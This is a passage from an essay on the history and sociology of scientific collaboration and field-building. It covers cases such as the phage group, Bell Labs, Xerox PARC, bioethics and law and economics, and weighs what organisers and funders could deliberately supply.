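Delbrück planned much of what came next, though nobody could have planned the slot machine. In 1944 he persuaded the few people in the field to use the same seven phages and the same strain of bacteria, so that they could check and build on one another's results. A year later he organised the first summer phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* describes the first class as small but diverse. Over a few weeks, newcomers, including physicists with no training in biology, learned to do the basic experiments themselves. After Delbrück returned to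 Caltech in 1947, many later leaders of molecular biology were students or postdocs in his group. He took people camping in the desert, and he was notorious for telling speakers that he did not believe a word they had said.

The whole effort was cheap. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay Delbrück's salary during the war, and the course needed only benches, glassware and a few people's time. Another laboratory could have afforded it, but would have had more trouble finding a technique so quick to learn and so informative, or a teacher whose approval ambitious people wanted so badly.

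*The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) traces the group's growth into an established specialty through four stages. The group fits these stages well, but Mullins derived them from this case. The group ended because it had succeeded. Delbrück, who never found the paradox he was looking for, turned in the 1950s to studying how a fungus responds to light. Cold Spring Harbor stopped the original course in 1970, by which time students could learn the subject in ordinary university departments.

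Delbrück's choice of shared materials made the members better critics of one another's experiments, but it also kept them from seeing an important phenomenon. The seven standard phages normally kill the bacteria they infect, but other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück long doubted that this happened at all. André Lwoff confirmed that it did in Paris around 1950, working with a different bacterium.

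It is also hard to say how much the group added. Some people who took the course were already looking for a way into biology and might have found another. James Watson was Luria's student, but he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge, using X-ray evidence from London that did not come from phage research.

### Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories had much more money. It was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Local telephone companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue, and AT&T spent some of this on research. Managers could therefore fund work that might take twenty years to prove useful. In the late 1960s, according to Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012), Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, including some 1,200 with doctorates.

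The main organiser was Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and later president. When the Depression hiring freeze ended, he recruited young physicists from the best universities, among them William Shockley. He told Shockley that the telephone system would one day need electronic switches in place of mechanical ones. The vacuum tubes that amplified long-distance calls also burned out and used a lot of power. The telephone network continually produced practical problems like these, and some of them required new physics to solve.

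Kelly also influenced the building at Murray Hill, New Jersey, which opened in the early 1940s. It had movable partitions, and corridors so long that people walking to lunch almost always met colleagues from other specialities. In 1945 he set up a group on the physics of solids that deliberately mixed theorists, experimenters, chemists and engineers.

Two members of this group, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, made the first transistor in December 1947. Kelly had planned nearly everything around them, but not how they came to work together. Murray Hill was overcrowded when Bardeen arrived, so he had to share an office with Brattain and another experimenter, and he got interested in their work. Some of the young physicists had also formed their own study group before the war to learn the new quantum theory of solids. Kelly had hired the sort of people who would start one, and he gave them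 enough freedom to do it.

The closeness did not last. Shockley, who led the group, had not taken part in the crucial experiments and resented it. He worked out a better kind of transistor mostly by himself, then kept Bardeen away from the most interesting problems. Bardeen left in 1951. One manager had broken up a highly productive partnership, even though the building, the money and the supply of problems had not changed.

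Gertner tells a story about the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, who wondered why some employees had so many more patents than others. The only thing they could find that the productive employees had in common was that they often ate breakfast or lunch with Harry Nyquist, a quiet engineer who asked good questions. Nyquist may have made the difference, or he may have preferred to eat with inventive people. To judge his influence, we would also need to know how many people ate with him and invented nothing.

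Bell Labs declined as its protected income fell. The American government broke up AT&T in 1984, and the laboratories' later owners faced competition. They cut long-term research, and in 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, the owner at the time, withdrew from basic physics. Because the money and the research declined together, the case suggests that assured funding was necessary for work on this scale. It doesn't show that funding was sufficient, since other rich American companies also had research laboratories and few of them have a comparable reputation.

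Bell Labs was also not necessary for its most famous invention, the transistor. Two German physicists working near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, made a very similar one in 1948, apparently without knowing about the American version. Bell Labs may have sped up the invention by only a few months, though it was probably much better placed to develop the device.

### From ARPA to Xerox PARC

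In the early 1960s most computer users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, believed people should work with the machine directly, as if in conversation. In 1962 he joined the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a small office in the American Defense Department, with about $10 million a year to spend on computing. M. Mitchell Waldrop's *The Dream Machine* (2001) tells the story at length.

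Licklider chose people whose judgement he trusted and gave them large sums for several years, without sending each proposal to review panels. Most of the money went to a few places such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, where it also supported graduate students. In 1963 he sent the main researchers a memo, jokingly addressed to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network", about how their separate systems might work together.

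Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966 to 1969, brought the project leaders together every year. Each had to present his work and defend it against the others, and Taylor learned from these arguments whom to trust. Graduate students had their own meeting, so they got to know one another before they had jobs. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, grew out of the same programme and gave the groups another reason to cooperate.

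Much of this work came together at Xerox PARC, the company's laboratory in Palo Alto, California. Several outside events made PARC possible; Licklider and Taylor had not planned it. In 1969 Congress restricted military money to research with a direct military purpose, which made ARPA a less comfortable source of funding. Around the same time, a start-up that some of the best ARPA-trained engineers had founded in Berkeley ran out of money. Xerox was rich from photocopiers and worried about the future of paper. It opened PARC in 1970 and hired Taylor, who knew from the yearly meetings whom to recruit.

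By 1973 Taylor's colleagues had built the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and a screen that could display a page as it would look in print. They soon linked the machines in a network and used them for their own work, so the designers had to put up with any faults themselves. Taylor also ran a weekly meeting where one person presented an idea and the others tried to refute it. When neither side in a disagreement could state the other's position to the other's satisfaction, he tried to get them to the point where both could, without insisting that anyone agree. Another organiser could easily copy this practice, though people might not go along with it for someone they respected less than Taylor.

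Xerox made a lot of money from PARC's laser printer, but it was slow to sell personal computers and left most of that market to others. Taylor quarrelled with his managers and resigned in 1983. Many of his best researchers followed him to a new laboratory at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. This suggests that the group was more attached to Taylor and to one another than to the building or to Xerox.

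ARPA's method of choosing good people and leaving them alone may not deserve all the credit for its success in computing. Licklider also ran a second ARPA programme, in the behavioural sciences, which hardly ever appears in histories of innovation. The comparison is rough, since the budgets and the problems were different. Still, computers in the 1960s were getting cheaper and more powerful every year regardless of how the research was managed, which helped make ideas that were extravagant in 1962 practical by 1973.

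### Friendship on remote islands

Historians reconstructed these three cases mostly afterwards, from papers and the memories of people who knew how the story ended. The sociologist John Parker instead studied a group while it was working. His book *Island Time* is based on a fifteen-year ethnography, in which he attended meetings, observed people and talked with them. The group was what Parker (2025) calls a "theory group", a small group that develops a new theory and then tries to get other scientists to accept it.

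He studied the Resilience Alliance, a group of ecologists and social scientists. They define resilience as the amount of change a system can absorb while keeping its structure and function. A lake, for example, may stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, then suddenly turn green and stay that way. The ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling set out the idea in 1973, and he and his colleagues later extended it from lakes and forests to the people who depend on them.

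The Alliance, which dates from 1997, was more carefully designed than the phage group. *Case Study and Methods* (Parker, 2025) reports that Holling had developed his own theory of how groups should interact, tested it in earlier collaborations, and brought the practices he had refined into the Alliance. Its members met on remote islands, where they could not slip away to other appointments, and they called these meetings "island time". In Holling's memoir, *Bubbles and Spirals* (2017), his neighbour Jon Schnute describes him breaking the ice with unexpected parties, limericks and good wine. The memoir also describes summers that Holling spent as a student in a fire ranger's cabin in an Ontario forest, with no road, electricity or contact with the outside world, where the team became immersed in the work and in each other's company. The island meetings may have been an attempt to recreate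 this experience.

In *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), Parker and Edward Hackett explained how the meetings worked. Short, intense periods together in isolated places produced trust and excitement, which made people willing to offer half-formed ideas. Solidarity then helped the members keep going when other scientists doubted them. This resembles Randall Collins's account of the energy people get from meeting face to face.

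But Parker and Hackett also found that the same feelings made criticism harder to manage. People who have become friends while defending an unpopular theory find it hard to tell each other that part of it is wrong, and newcomers who raise doubts can seem disloyal. Outside critics may suspect that the members believe the theory because they like one another. Even Schnute, a friend, admits that he was sceptical at first because resilience theory seemed to lack the foundations a science needs.

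Michael Farrell's *Collaborative Circles* (2001) provides a longer sequence in which to place this trouble. Farrell studied six groups, among them the French Impressionists and the Inklings, the Oxford circle of J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis. He described seven stages:

1. People of similar standing meet and become friends.
2. They rebel against the authorities in their field.
3. They argue their way to a shared vision.
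4. They do their creative work, often in pairs who show each other unfinished pieces.
5. They act together in public, for instance by holding an exhibition or founding a journal.
6. They separate, as careers and jealousies pull them apart.
7. Some of them meet again later, out of nostalgia.

Not every circle completes the sequence. The phage group fits it loosely, with Delbrück and Luria as one of the pairs, but Bell Labs fits badly, because Kelly hired its members and gave them a boss. Ugo Corte later used a study of an emerging sport to extend the theory to how such circles obtain resources. In Farrell's sequence, a circle most needs organisation and money at the fifth stage, after much of the creative work and just before it breaks up. A sponsor who waits until a group has a name and a public project may therefore be funding it near its end.

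The Resilience Alliance reached a crisis when it tried to continue beyond this stage. It had taken in younger researchers, the Resilience Alliance Young Scholars, to whom Holling dedicated his memoir. A group needs such people to last, but they had not shared the early years, and each new member made it harder to keep the intimacy that had attracted them. *Collapse* (Parker, 2025) follows the last three island meetings. Members struggled to turn a group of friends into a formal organisation without losing their old practices and relationships. They disagreed about its future and lost some of their early faith in it. Parker describes them, in the terms of their own theory, as stuck in a resilient but undesirable state. They deliberately dissolved the group and reorganised.

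Parker's long observation is a strength because he recorded the quarrels as they happened, without knowing the outcome. But he was not a neutral observer. At pivotal moments the leaders asked him for guidance based on his research, and his answers shaped their decisions. He has also consulted for the Stockholm Resilience Center, which works on the same subject, according to the University of Oslo's *Academic Interests and Professional Background* page on him. So when the group behaved as his account would predict, his advice may have been part of the reason.

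### The groups nobody remembers

All these groups had long conversations, frank criticism and a problem that everyone cared about. Forgotten groups may have had all three too, so having them may not be enough to make a group creative.

Suppose, for example, that there have been 10,000 small research groups and 100 of them became famous. Historians study all 100 and find that 80 held regular retreats. Whether retreats are linked to fame depends on what share of the other 9,900 groups also held them.

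| | If 80% of the forgotten groups held retreats | If 20% of the forgotten groups held retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fame with retreats | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Chance of fame without retreats | 1.0% | 0.25% |

In the first case retreats make no difference, while in the second a group with retreats is about fifteen times as likely to become famous. The 100 histories would be the same in both cases. Even the second result would not prove that retreats cause success, since promising groups may find it easier to get funding for retreats.

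A few studies have also looked at ordinary groups. In *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews surveyed about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 laboratories and compared their working conditions with ratings of their performance. Research groups tended to become less useful after their first four or five years together. The older groups that stayed effective were those whose members still liked working together but also argued about ideas. So the mix of closeness and criticism that Taylor wanted at PARC was associated with better work in ordinary groups. But Pelz and Andrews couldn't tell which came first, and it may be easier to enjoy an argument in a group that is doing well.

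The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in California offers another wide sample. The US National Science Foundation began funding it in 1995, after ecologists had planned such a centre at a workshop. It brings together working groups of scientists from different institutions, often for a few days at a time, to combine existing data. Stephanie Hampton and Parker studied more than 200 of these groups and found that those which met in person more often published more papers. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, which hosts the centre, they concluded that long hours of work together, away from distractions, sped up the flow of ideas, built trust and limited conflict.

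This is better evidence for seclusion than the Resilience Alliance is, because nobody chose the 200 groups for being brilliant. But the centre had picked them from competing applications, and a group that is making progress has a good reason to meet again. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their quality. An abstract for a talk on both organisations at a 2013 meeting of the AAAS, the main general association of American scientists, conceded that knowledge of which social conditions best support such work was still insufficient to guide policy or leaders.

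### What an organiser could supply

The histories are more useful for the narrower question of whether anyone could have provided a given feature on purpose. Organisers could clearly provide much of the structure. Delbrück arranged a course and a common set of materials, and Kelly got a building and a mixed group of specialists. Taylor arranged yearly meetings, and Holling took people to islands. These arrangements were all deliberate, though none of them guaranteed good work.

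Funding was also something people could control, but the amount varied too much to have been the main ingredient. The phage course cost very little, while the solid-state group at Bell Labs depended on the income of a telephone monopoly. The terms of the funding may matter more than the amount. In both corporate cases and at ARPA, researchers could count on support for several years and did not have to justify each step. Any foundation could offer longer grants, even though few could match a monopoly's income.

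An organiser can choose a shared problem but cannot make it solvable. Phages were simple enough to give clear answers in the 1940s, and computers became cheap enough for one person to have one in the 1970s. Delbrück chose his problem very well, but his stated goal was to find new laws of physics, and a committee judging his group by that goal would have had to report a failure.

The particular people in a group are the hardest part to supply. At Bell Labs, Kelly could put Bardeen in a group with Brattain, but he couldn't make Shockley generous. The cases of Taylor and Holling are more encouraging, because each got good work from more than one group, which would be less likely if they had just been lucky once. Some of their skill must have carried over from one group to the next. But Taylor took many of the same researchers with him to his next laboratory, and Holling was there himself to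 make his methods work. A better test would be for someone less charismatic to use Holling's methods with strangers, and for somebody to keep records even if nothing came of it.

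## Fields that funders set out to create

A foundation that wants to create a new field has to get hundreds of strangers at dozens of institutions to take up a subject. Several foundations have tried, and Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy cover many of these attempts.

Muehlhauser started with existing collections of philanthropic successes and suggestions from colleagues, then picked cases that had good written histories or resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement in America, and he warns that his impressions of the cases after bioethics are "even more likely to be mistaken". His conclusion that the obvious methods often work is therefore an impression from mostly successful cases, not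 a measured success rate.

Muehlhauser's prototypical case is geriatrics, the medicine of old age. By the early 1980s it already had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but it was small for a country whose largest generation would soon grow old. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to enlarge the field, and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for centres, research and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. It also helped get questions about old people into the medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Some of this worked well and some was disappointing, and he found it hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

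American environmentalism, by contrast, grew very fast without a funder's plan. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave early money to many of the new organisations, but they had almost nothing to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day. This is a reason to be careful about crediting funders' plans for the growth of other fields.

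### Bioethics

At a Christmas party in 1968 the philosopher Daniel Callahan suggested a centre on the moral problems of medicine to his neighbour Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist. In *From the Foundation Up* (2017), Callahan admits he had "only the fuzziest idea" of where this would lead. Neither man had ever run an organisation or raised money. In an essay for the Hastings Center's fiftieth anniversary, Callahan recalled that they opened what became the Center in 1969 on the second floor of his house. He expected a staff of four or five at most and a budget below $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s, with steady support from the Rockefeller foundations and others, it had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million. Its summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to the subject.

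The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in July 1971 and set up professorships and a degree programme with the philosophy department. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. John D. Rockefeller III had advised Callahan and Gaylin to keep Hastings out of universities, and according to *Bioethics Centers* they did so for fear of losing its mix of disciplines. Both arrangements worked, but almost all of the dozens of centres that followed were in universities, which could offer students a qualification and scholars a permanent job.

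These institutes took up the subject that the American Medical Association had left to each doctor's conscience, and doctors still did not want outsiders to take it over. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed commission to study the ethics of new medical techniques. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him that such a body would be "an insult to your doctors". Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help.

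In 1974 Congress created a national commission on research with human subjects. The commission hired Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, to write down its principles. The resulting Belmont Report became one of the most influential documents in the field. Beauchamp was already writing a textbook with his colleague James Childress. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, there were hardly any other textbooks, because nobody had needed one before. So a generation of doctors learned the subject in terms that two philosophers had worked out at a foundation-funded institute.

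The order of events helps separate the funders' influence from that of the scandals. The doctor Henry Beecher exposed a series of abusive experiments on patients in 1966, before either institute existed. But newspapers didn't reveal the Tuskegee study until 1972, when both institutes were already running, so it can't explain why they were founded, though it helps explain why officials wanted their advice. Official pressure could also work much faster than any foundation. In 1983 only 4.3% of larger American hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission recommended such committees and published a model law for setting them up, and within two years the share had risen to 60%.

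Historians have not settled how much the money mattered. Schütz (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity*, repeats the historian Robert Baker's observation that they agree on how bioethics arose but not on why. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom Muehlhauser quotes, think it highly likely that the field "would have been stillborn" without early grants. But they mean grants from foundations and federal agencies together, and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a government body, was one of the largest supporters. They also say that nobody has the data to compare the sources of funding over time. Baker puts more weight on the gap that American doctors had left, and on the contrast with Europe mentioned earlier. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical bodies dealt directly with governments on questions such as euthanasia and who should get dialysis, and would-be bioethicists had only a minor role.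 This comparison is good evidence that the gap was important, but it doesn't show what would have filled it if the foundations had stayed away. Lawyers might have done so, or the doctors might have changed their minds.

The evidence is better on whether the field became self-sustaining. According to Callahan, none of the large national foundations that had supported Hastings made regular grants for bioethics after the 1980s, to Hastings or anyone else. Between 1995 and 1998, only about 5% of the 1,000 largest American foundations made any grant in the subject. Yet bioethics kept growing, because medical schools and hospitals now needed people to teach courses and sit on committees. In the growth equation discussed earlier, the outside supply of recruits (F) had fallen, but a required course creates lasting jobs and introduces students to the field every year.

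Bioethics survived in a narrower form than Callahan had wanted. In 1973 he set out a plan for a discipline that would help doctors make decisions and also examine larger questions about medicine's place in society. Hastings started a second journal for long, reflective articles, but closed it in 1974 after two volumes. The field came to focus on practical clinical questions, such as how to improve consent forms. Callahan later said that the broader kind of work was "the harder one to get money for". Schütz argues that the plan itself was partly responsible, because in it Callahan told bioethicists to begin with the problems that doctors believed they had. Funders who judge a field by its usefulness to an established profession may get a field whose researchers help the profession but no longer question whether it is right.

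### Law and economics

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal rules, for example by asking whether a rule on accidents gives people a reason to take the right precautions. Muehlhauser bases his account on Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which he thinks might be the most impressive of the histories he read. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Aaron Director, one of its founders, came there with Volker Fund money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged.

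Early researchers in law and economics found it unusually easy to produce and publish new work. Douglas Baird, later dean of the Chicago law school, recalled that a major law review accepted one of his articles four days after he had the idea for it. No one had applied economics to whole areas of law, so a clever person could spend six weeks on family law and say something new. A funder could not have created this opportunity, and because of it the field is a poor guide for people whose problems are harder.

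Henry Manne, a law professor, turned law and economics into an organised field. He persuaded donors to pay for seminars lasting several weeks in which law professors learned economics. He also founded the first law-school centre for the subject, in Miami, and later ran a law school with a curriculum based on it. Another of his programmes, the Olin Fellows, supported economics students in taking a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his courses, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

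The 16 in 33 figure is impressive but hard to interpret. Someone who has studied economics and then wants a law degree is probably already thinking about an academic career, and we don't know what happened to similar students who did not get the fellowship. The figure for judges is also hard to interpret, because judges can attend a course without learning from it. But in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after they attended, and found that afterward they used more economic language and gave more conservative verdicts in economic cases. So the seminars seem to have changed what people did, at least among judges.

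The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the field from Manne and became its largest funder. In the early 1980s it began to pay for programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools did not want to fall behind, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes opened at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Columbia and several more. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into the subject, a small sum for the effect it had on American legal education. Rivalry between universities accounted for much of the spread. A foundation that started with less famous schools would have had to pay for each new programme without that rivalry to help it. Olin also had suitable people to fund, because Manne had been training them for a decade.

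Many of the same donors failed elsewhere, which makes the case more informative than most. In the 1970s they paid for conservative law firms that would bring cases in the public interest, as liberal firms already did. These firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who abandoned their free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a scathing report for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation. He advised organising by issue, competing in the universities, and no longer valuing activities, such as filing briefs in other people's cases, just because they were easy to count. Several foundations took the advice and moved their money. The firms founded around 1990 won far more important cases than the earlier ones.

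This is close to a comparison between two methods with the same aim and many of the same donors. But by 1990 Republican presidents had spent most of a decade appointing judges who were friendlier to conservative arguments, so even a mediocre firm might have done better then than in 1975.

Teles concludes that successful donors practise "spread betting combined with feedback and learning". They support several people whose judgement they trust, watch closely, and move their money when something goes wrong. They expect little from grand plans. The conservative donors accepted vague goals that would take decades, and relied more on their own impressions and reports from people they knew than on numerical targets. Teles also observes that the most valuable result of Manne's seminars, a network of professors, was a by-product. People came because the seminars were interesting, and fewer might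 have come to an event whose stated purpose was networking.

The danger of relying on trusted friends is that they may all share the same mistake. The donors avoided this because Horowitz was willing to tell them that most of what they had built was inadequate. Teles knows about this case because the movement succeeded, and historians are less likely to study a circle of donors who trusted one another and wasted their money. Teles also warns against copying the movement's organisations, since they were responses to its particular weaknesses.

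The ideas may have made funding unusually easy to find. Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism, the wider free-market movement that included Hayek and Director, succeeded above all because its policies suited large companies and rich people. Its members had been preparing since a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938, and they had an alternative ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited the established economic policies in the 1970s. As in bioethics, patrons had paid people to work on a subject before most officials had any use for it. A group without rich natural allies would find it harder to wait 35 years.

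### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Polanyi left open who should pay for a subject before it has begun to grow. Warren Weaver, a mathematician from Wisconsin, is the best-known funder who tried to fund a subject that early. He took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and soon persuaded the trustees to concentrate on biology, especially on bringing the instruments and exact methods of physics and chemistry into it. In the foundation's annual report for 1938 he called this work "molecular biology", a name hardly anyone else used yet.

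Much of the money paid for equipment, such as ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them very fast. Weaver also looked for physical scientists who might move into biology. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had made his name with minerals and small molecules, turned to haemoglobin and other proteins with Rockefeller money and Weaver's encouragement. Rockefeller money also funded Delbrück's fellowship at Caltech. The historian Lily Kay estimated that between 1932 and 1959 the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States alone.

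Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for the early discoveries of molecular biology had received Rockefeller money at some point. This fact, which admirers of the programme often cite, is weaker evidence of its effect than it seems, because a foundation that funds a large share of the promising people in a subject will have funded most of the eventual winners whether or not its grants helped them.

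Historians have argued about the programme for decades. Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) describes it as a partnership between Weaver and the scientists he funded. Weaver travelled constantly, visited laboratories and asked scientists whom they respected, then negotiated with the people he wanted to support. He had a direction in mind, but he could only fund what scientists were able and willing to do. In Kohler's account, he noticed opportunities early and expanded them.

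Kay attributes more influence to the foundation and is more critical of the result. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), she argues that molecular biology took the form it did because the foundation and a few leading institutions, above all Caltech, favoured one way of studying life, and not simply because it was the next step in biology. That approach relied on expensive instruments and large cooperative projects, and it focused on proteins. She connects this preference to the trustees' hope that science would one day make human behaviour easier to control. If she is right, the programme did shape a field, perhaps crowding out other kinds of biology that we can no longer identify.

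Pnina Abir-Am had challenged the foundation's reputation earlier, in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*. She argued that its officers claimed too much credit in retrospect. In her view, the programme mainly transferred techniques from physics to biology and strengthened scientists who were already powerful, while doing little for people with more original ideas. One example in her later work was a Cambridge group around the biochemist Joseph Needham. The foundation rejected the group's request in the 1930s for an institute to study biological form using mathematics, physics and chemistry. In 1984 the journal printed replies from several historians, including Robert Olby, who re-examined Weaver's support for Pauling and William Astbury, a pioneer of X-ray studies of biological fibres.

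The three disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Weaver could have moved Pauling into biology, as Kohler would say, and still have missed Needham, as Abir-Am would say. Whether he "made" the field depends on who else might have paid for it. In the 1930s American universities were poor and the federal government supported little academic science, so scientists who wanted an ultracentrifuge had few other sources of money. The foundation therefore probably brought some work forward by years. After the war, governments spent far more than the foundation ever had, and many physicists were looking for a new subject anyway.

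The programme's main bet was also partly wrong. Like most biochemists at the time, Weaver expected the secrets of life to lie in proteins, but the discovery that made molecular biology famous, in 1953, was the structure of DNA. X-ray methods that scientists had developed largely for fibres and proteins helped to reveal that structure, so the money for tools proved useful even though the theory behind it was mistaken. This is an argument for funding instruments and training in a young field before anyone has identified its central question.

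A historian could settle more of the dispute by comparing how the scientists whom the foundation nearly supported fared with how those it did support fared. Statistical studies of grants now make this kind of comparison. But one man made many of this programme's decisions after private conversations, so it would be hard to identify who nearly received support.

### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics companies have been freezing people since the 1960s, but by about 2015 they had preserved only around 250. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularized in a 1986 book, was an effort to build tiny machines that could assemble almost any object atom by atom. Philanthropists sustained both fields, but neither attracted much scientific attention.

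Muehlhauser suspects that both fields suffered because their advocates courted publicity too soon and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists were annoyed that something unproven was getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly believed it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates were alienating the cryobiologists and chemists they most needed to recruit.

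The cryobiologists then organised against the cryonicists, according to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who may be biased. The cryobiologists' professional societies denied membership to people involved in cryonics and asked others to resign. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and they urged a California board that regulated funeral directors to shut the cryonicists down.

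Drexler's defeat was more public. On 1 December 2003 a chemistry magazine published an exchange of letters in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, told him that his assemblers were impossible. Two days later President Bush signed a law that provided $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. Drexler had helped make the term attractive to politicians, but none of the money was set aside for his kind of nanotechnology. It went to other scientists, mostly for new materials made by variations on ordinary chemistry.

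A simpler rival explanation is that both fields stayed small because their central claims were weak. If so, neighbouring scientists were right to keep away, and treating them more politely would have changed little. Muehlhauser accepts that this might explain everything. These two fields can't show which explanation is right, because each had both bad relations with neighbouring scientists and doubtful claims. We would need ambitious fields that had only one of these problems.

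### Ten technologies and how long they took

In *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining*, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that each aimed to develop a particular technology. They counted a field as self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on "a particular small group of people or funding sources". In practice, they looked for varied funding, many research groups that kept seeking it, and a shared identity. Their test is easier to pass than the definition based on recruits and departures, because a field that depends entirely on several governments would meet it.

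For nearly every field they went through the years from 1920 to 2020 and recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a famous advocate or a working prototype. They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, explain their choice of year for each:

| Field | Year | What happened around then |
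|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having secret programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought scattered researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | The first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The American government announced its interest, after an algorithm that threatened codes |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* demonstrated the first designed circuits |
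| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A national nanotechnology programme, and several active groups |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | A public tasting of the first burger |

The eight fields that became self-sustaining took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work, with a median of 18. The slowest was clean meat, counted from about 1950. The other two fields, molecular nanotechnology (under the name of atomically precise manufacturing) and a programme to reverse ageing, were not yet self-sustaining, one after 31 years and the other after 40. Allowing for these unfinished cases, the estimated average is 31 years, which is further ahead than most foundations plan.

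All eight successful fields received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure before they became self-sustaining. But in some of them this funding began more than ten years earlier, and the two unsuccessful fields had also had it for a decade or more, so it doesn't seem to be enough. Snodin also found that a famous advocate, public enthusiasm and competition between countries were often missing when a field became self-sustaining.

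Two factors divided the groups perfectly. The successful fields all had early prototypes and no resistance from mainstream scientists when they became self-sustaining, and the other two fields had neither advantage. This fits Muehlhauser's explanation and its rival equally well. The perfect split is also less striking than it looks, because a factor missing from two fields out of ten will be missing from exactly these two once in 45 times by chance, and there were 29 factors. Snodin also suspects that he and Kinniment came across these two fields through their own communities, which like ambitious ideas that mainstream science rejects.

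Some individual histories are more helpful. DNA nanotechnology also aims to build structures at the scale of molecules. Ned Seeman worked on it almost alone for about 20 years, producing impressive results that were not yet useful. Other groups joined him when better tools arrived around 2000. Clean meat had plenty of publicity before anyone had made a burger, including a place on *Time* magazine's list of breakthrough ideas for 2009. Snodin and Kinniment think it could have faded away in 2010, after the Dutch government cut its funding. More publicity in 2013, when there was a burger to eat, seems to have helped it a great deal.

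RNA vaccines suggest that a field can recover from doubts about the technology itself. Early results were promising, but in the mid-1990s the injections proved deadly in animals and funders lost interest. Two scientists kept working on the problem for about ten years, and interest returned once they had solved it. Based on these cases together, I think cryonics and Drexler's nanotechnology stayed small more because they lacked working results than because of publicity or bad manners. Still, hostile researchers in neighbouring fields can stop people from doing the experiments that would answer their objections.

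The dates in this study are somewhat suspect. For each field, the same person decided both which factors were present and when the field became self-sustaining, usually after only 10 to 20 hours of research that relied heavily on Wikipedia and web searches. That person could easily have favored a year in which several factors appeared together. When Snodin checked for this, he found a suspicious spike in the match between the factors and the chosen year. Self-sustaining fields can also decline. Snodin concedes that AI, which passed the test in 1956, may have lost this status at some point between 1960 and 2000.

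### Cases without a control group

The table lists the fields that funders tried to build. The times are approximate because each depends on a judgment about when the field began and when it had clearly succeeded.

| Field | What funders did | Outside cause | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Paid for two institutes, workshops and a few university programmes | New medical techniques, scandals, and a subject that doctors had left open | Most medical schools required it, and it grew after the foundations left | About 15 years |
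| Law and economics | Paid for seminars, fellowships and centres at leading law schools | Many easy problems, and a friendlier political climate from about 1980 | Part of mainstream legal scholarship | About 40 years from the start in Chicago, 10 to 15 from Manne's main programmes |
| Molecular biology | Paid for instruments and for physical scientists to move into biology | Government money and an influx of physicists after the war | A major science, though historians dispute the funder's share | 20 to 25 years |
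| Cryonics | Kept a small group going | None that helped much | Still outside mainstream science | Not achieved after 50 years |
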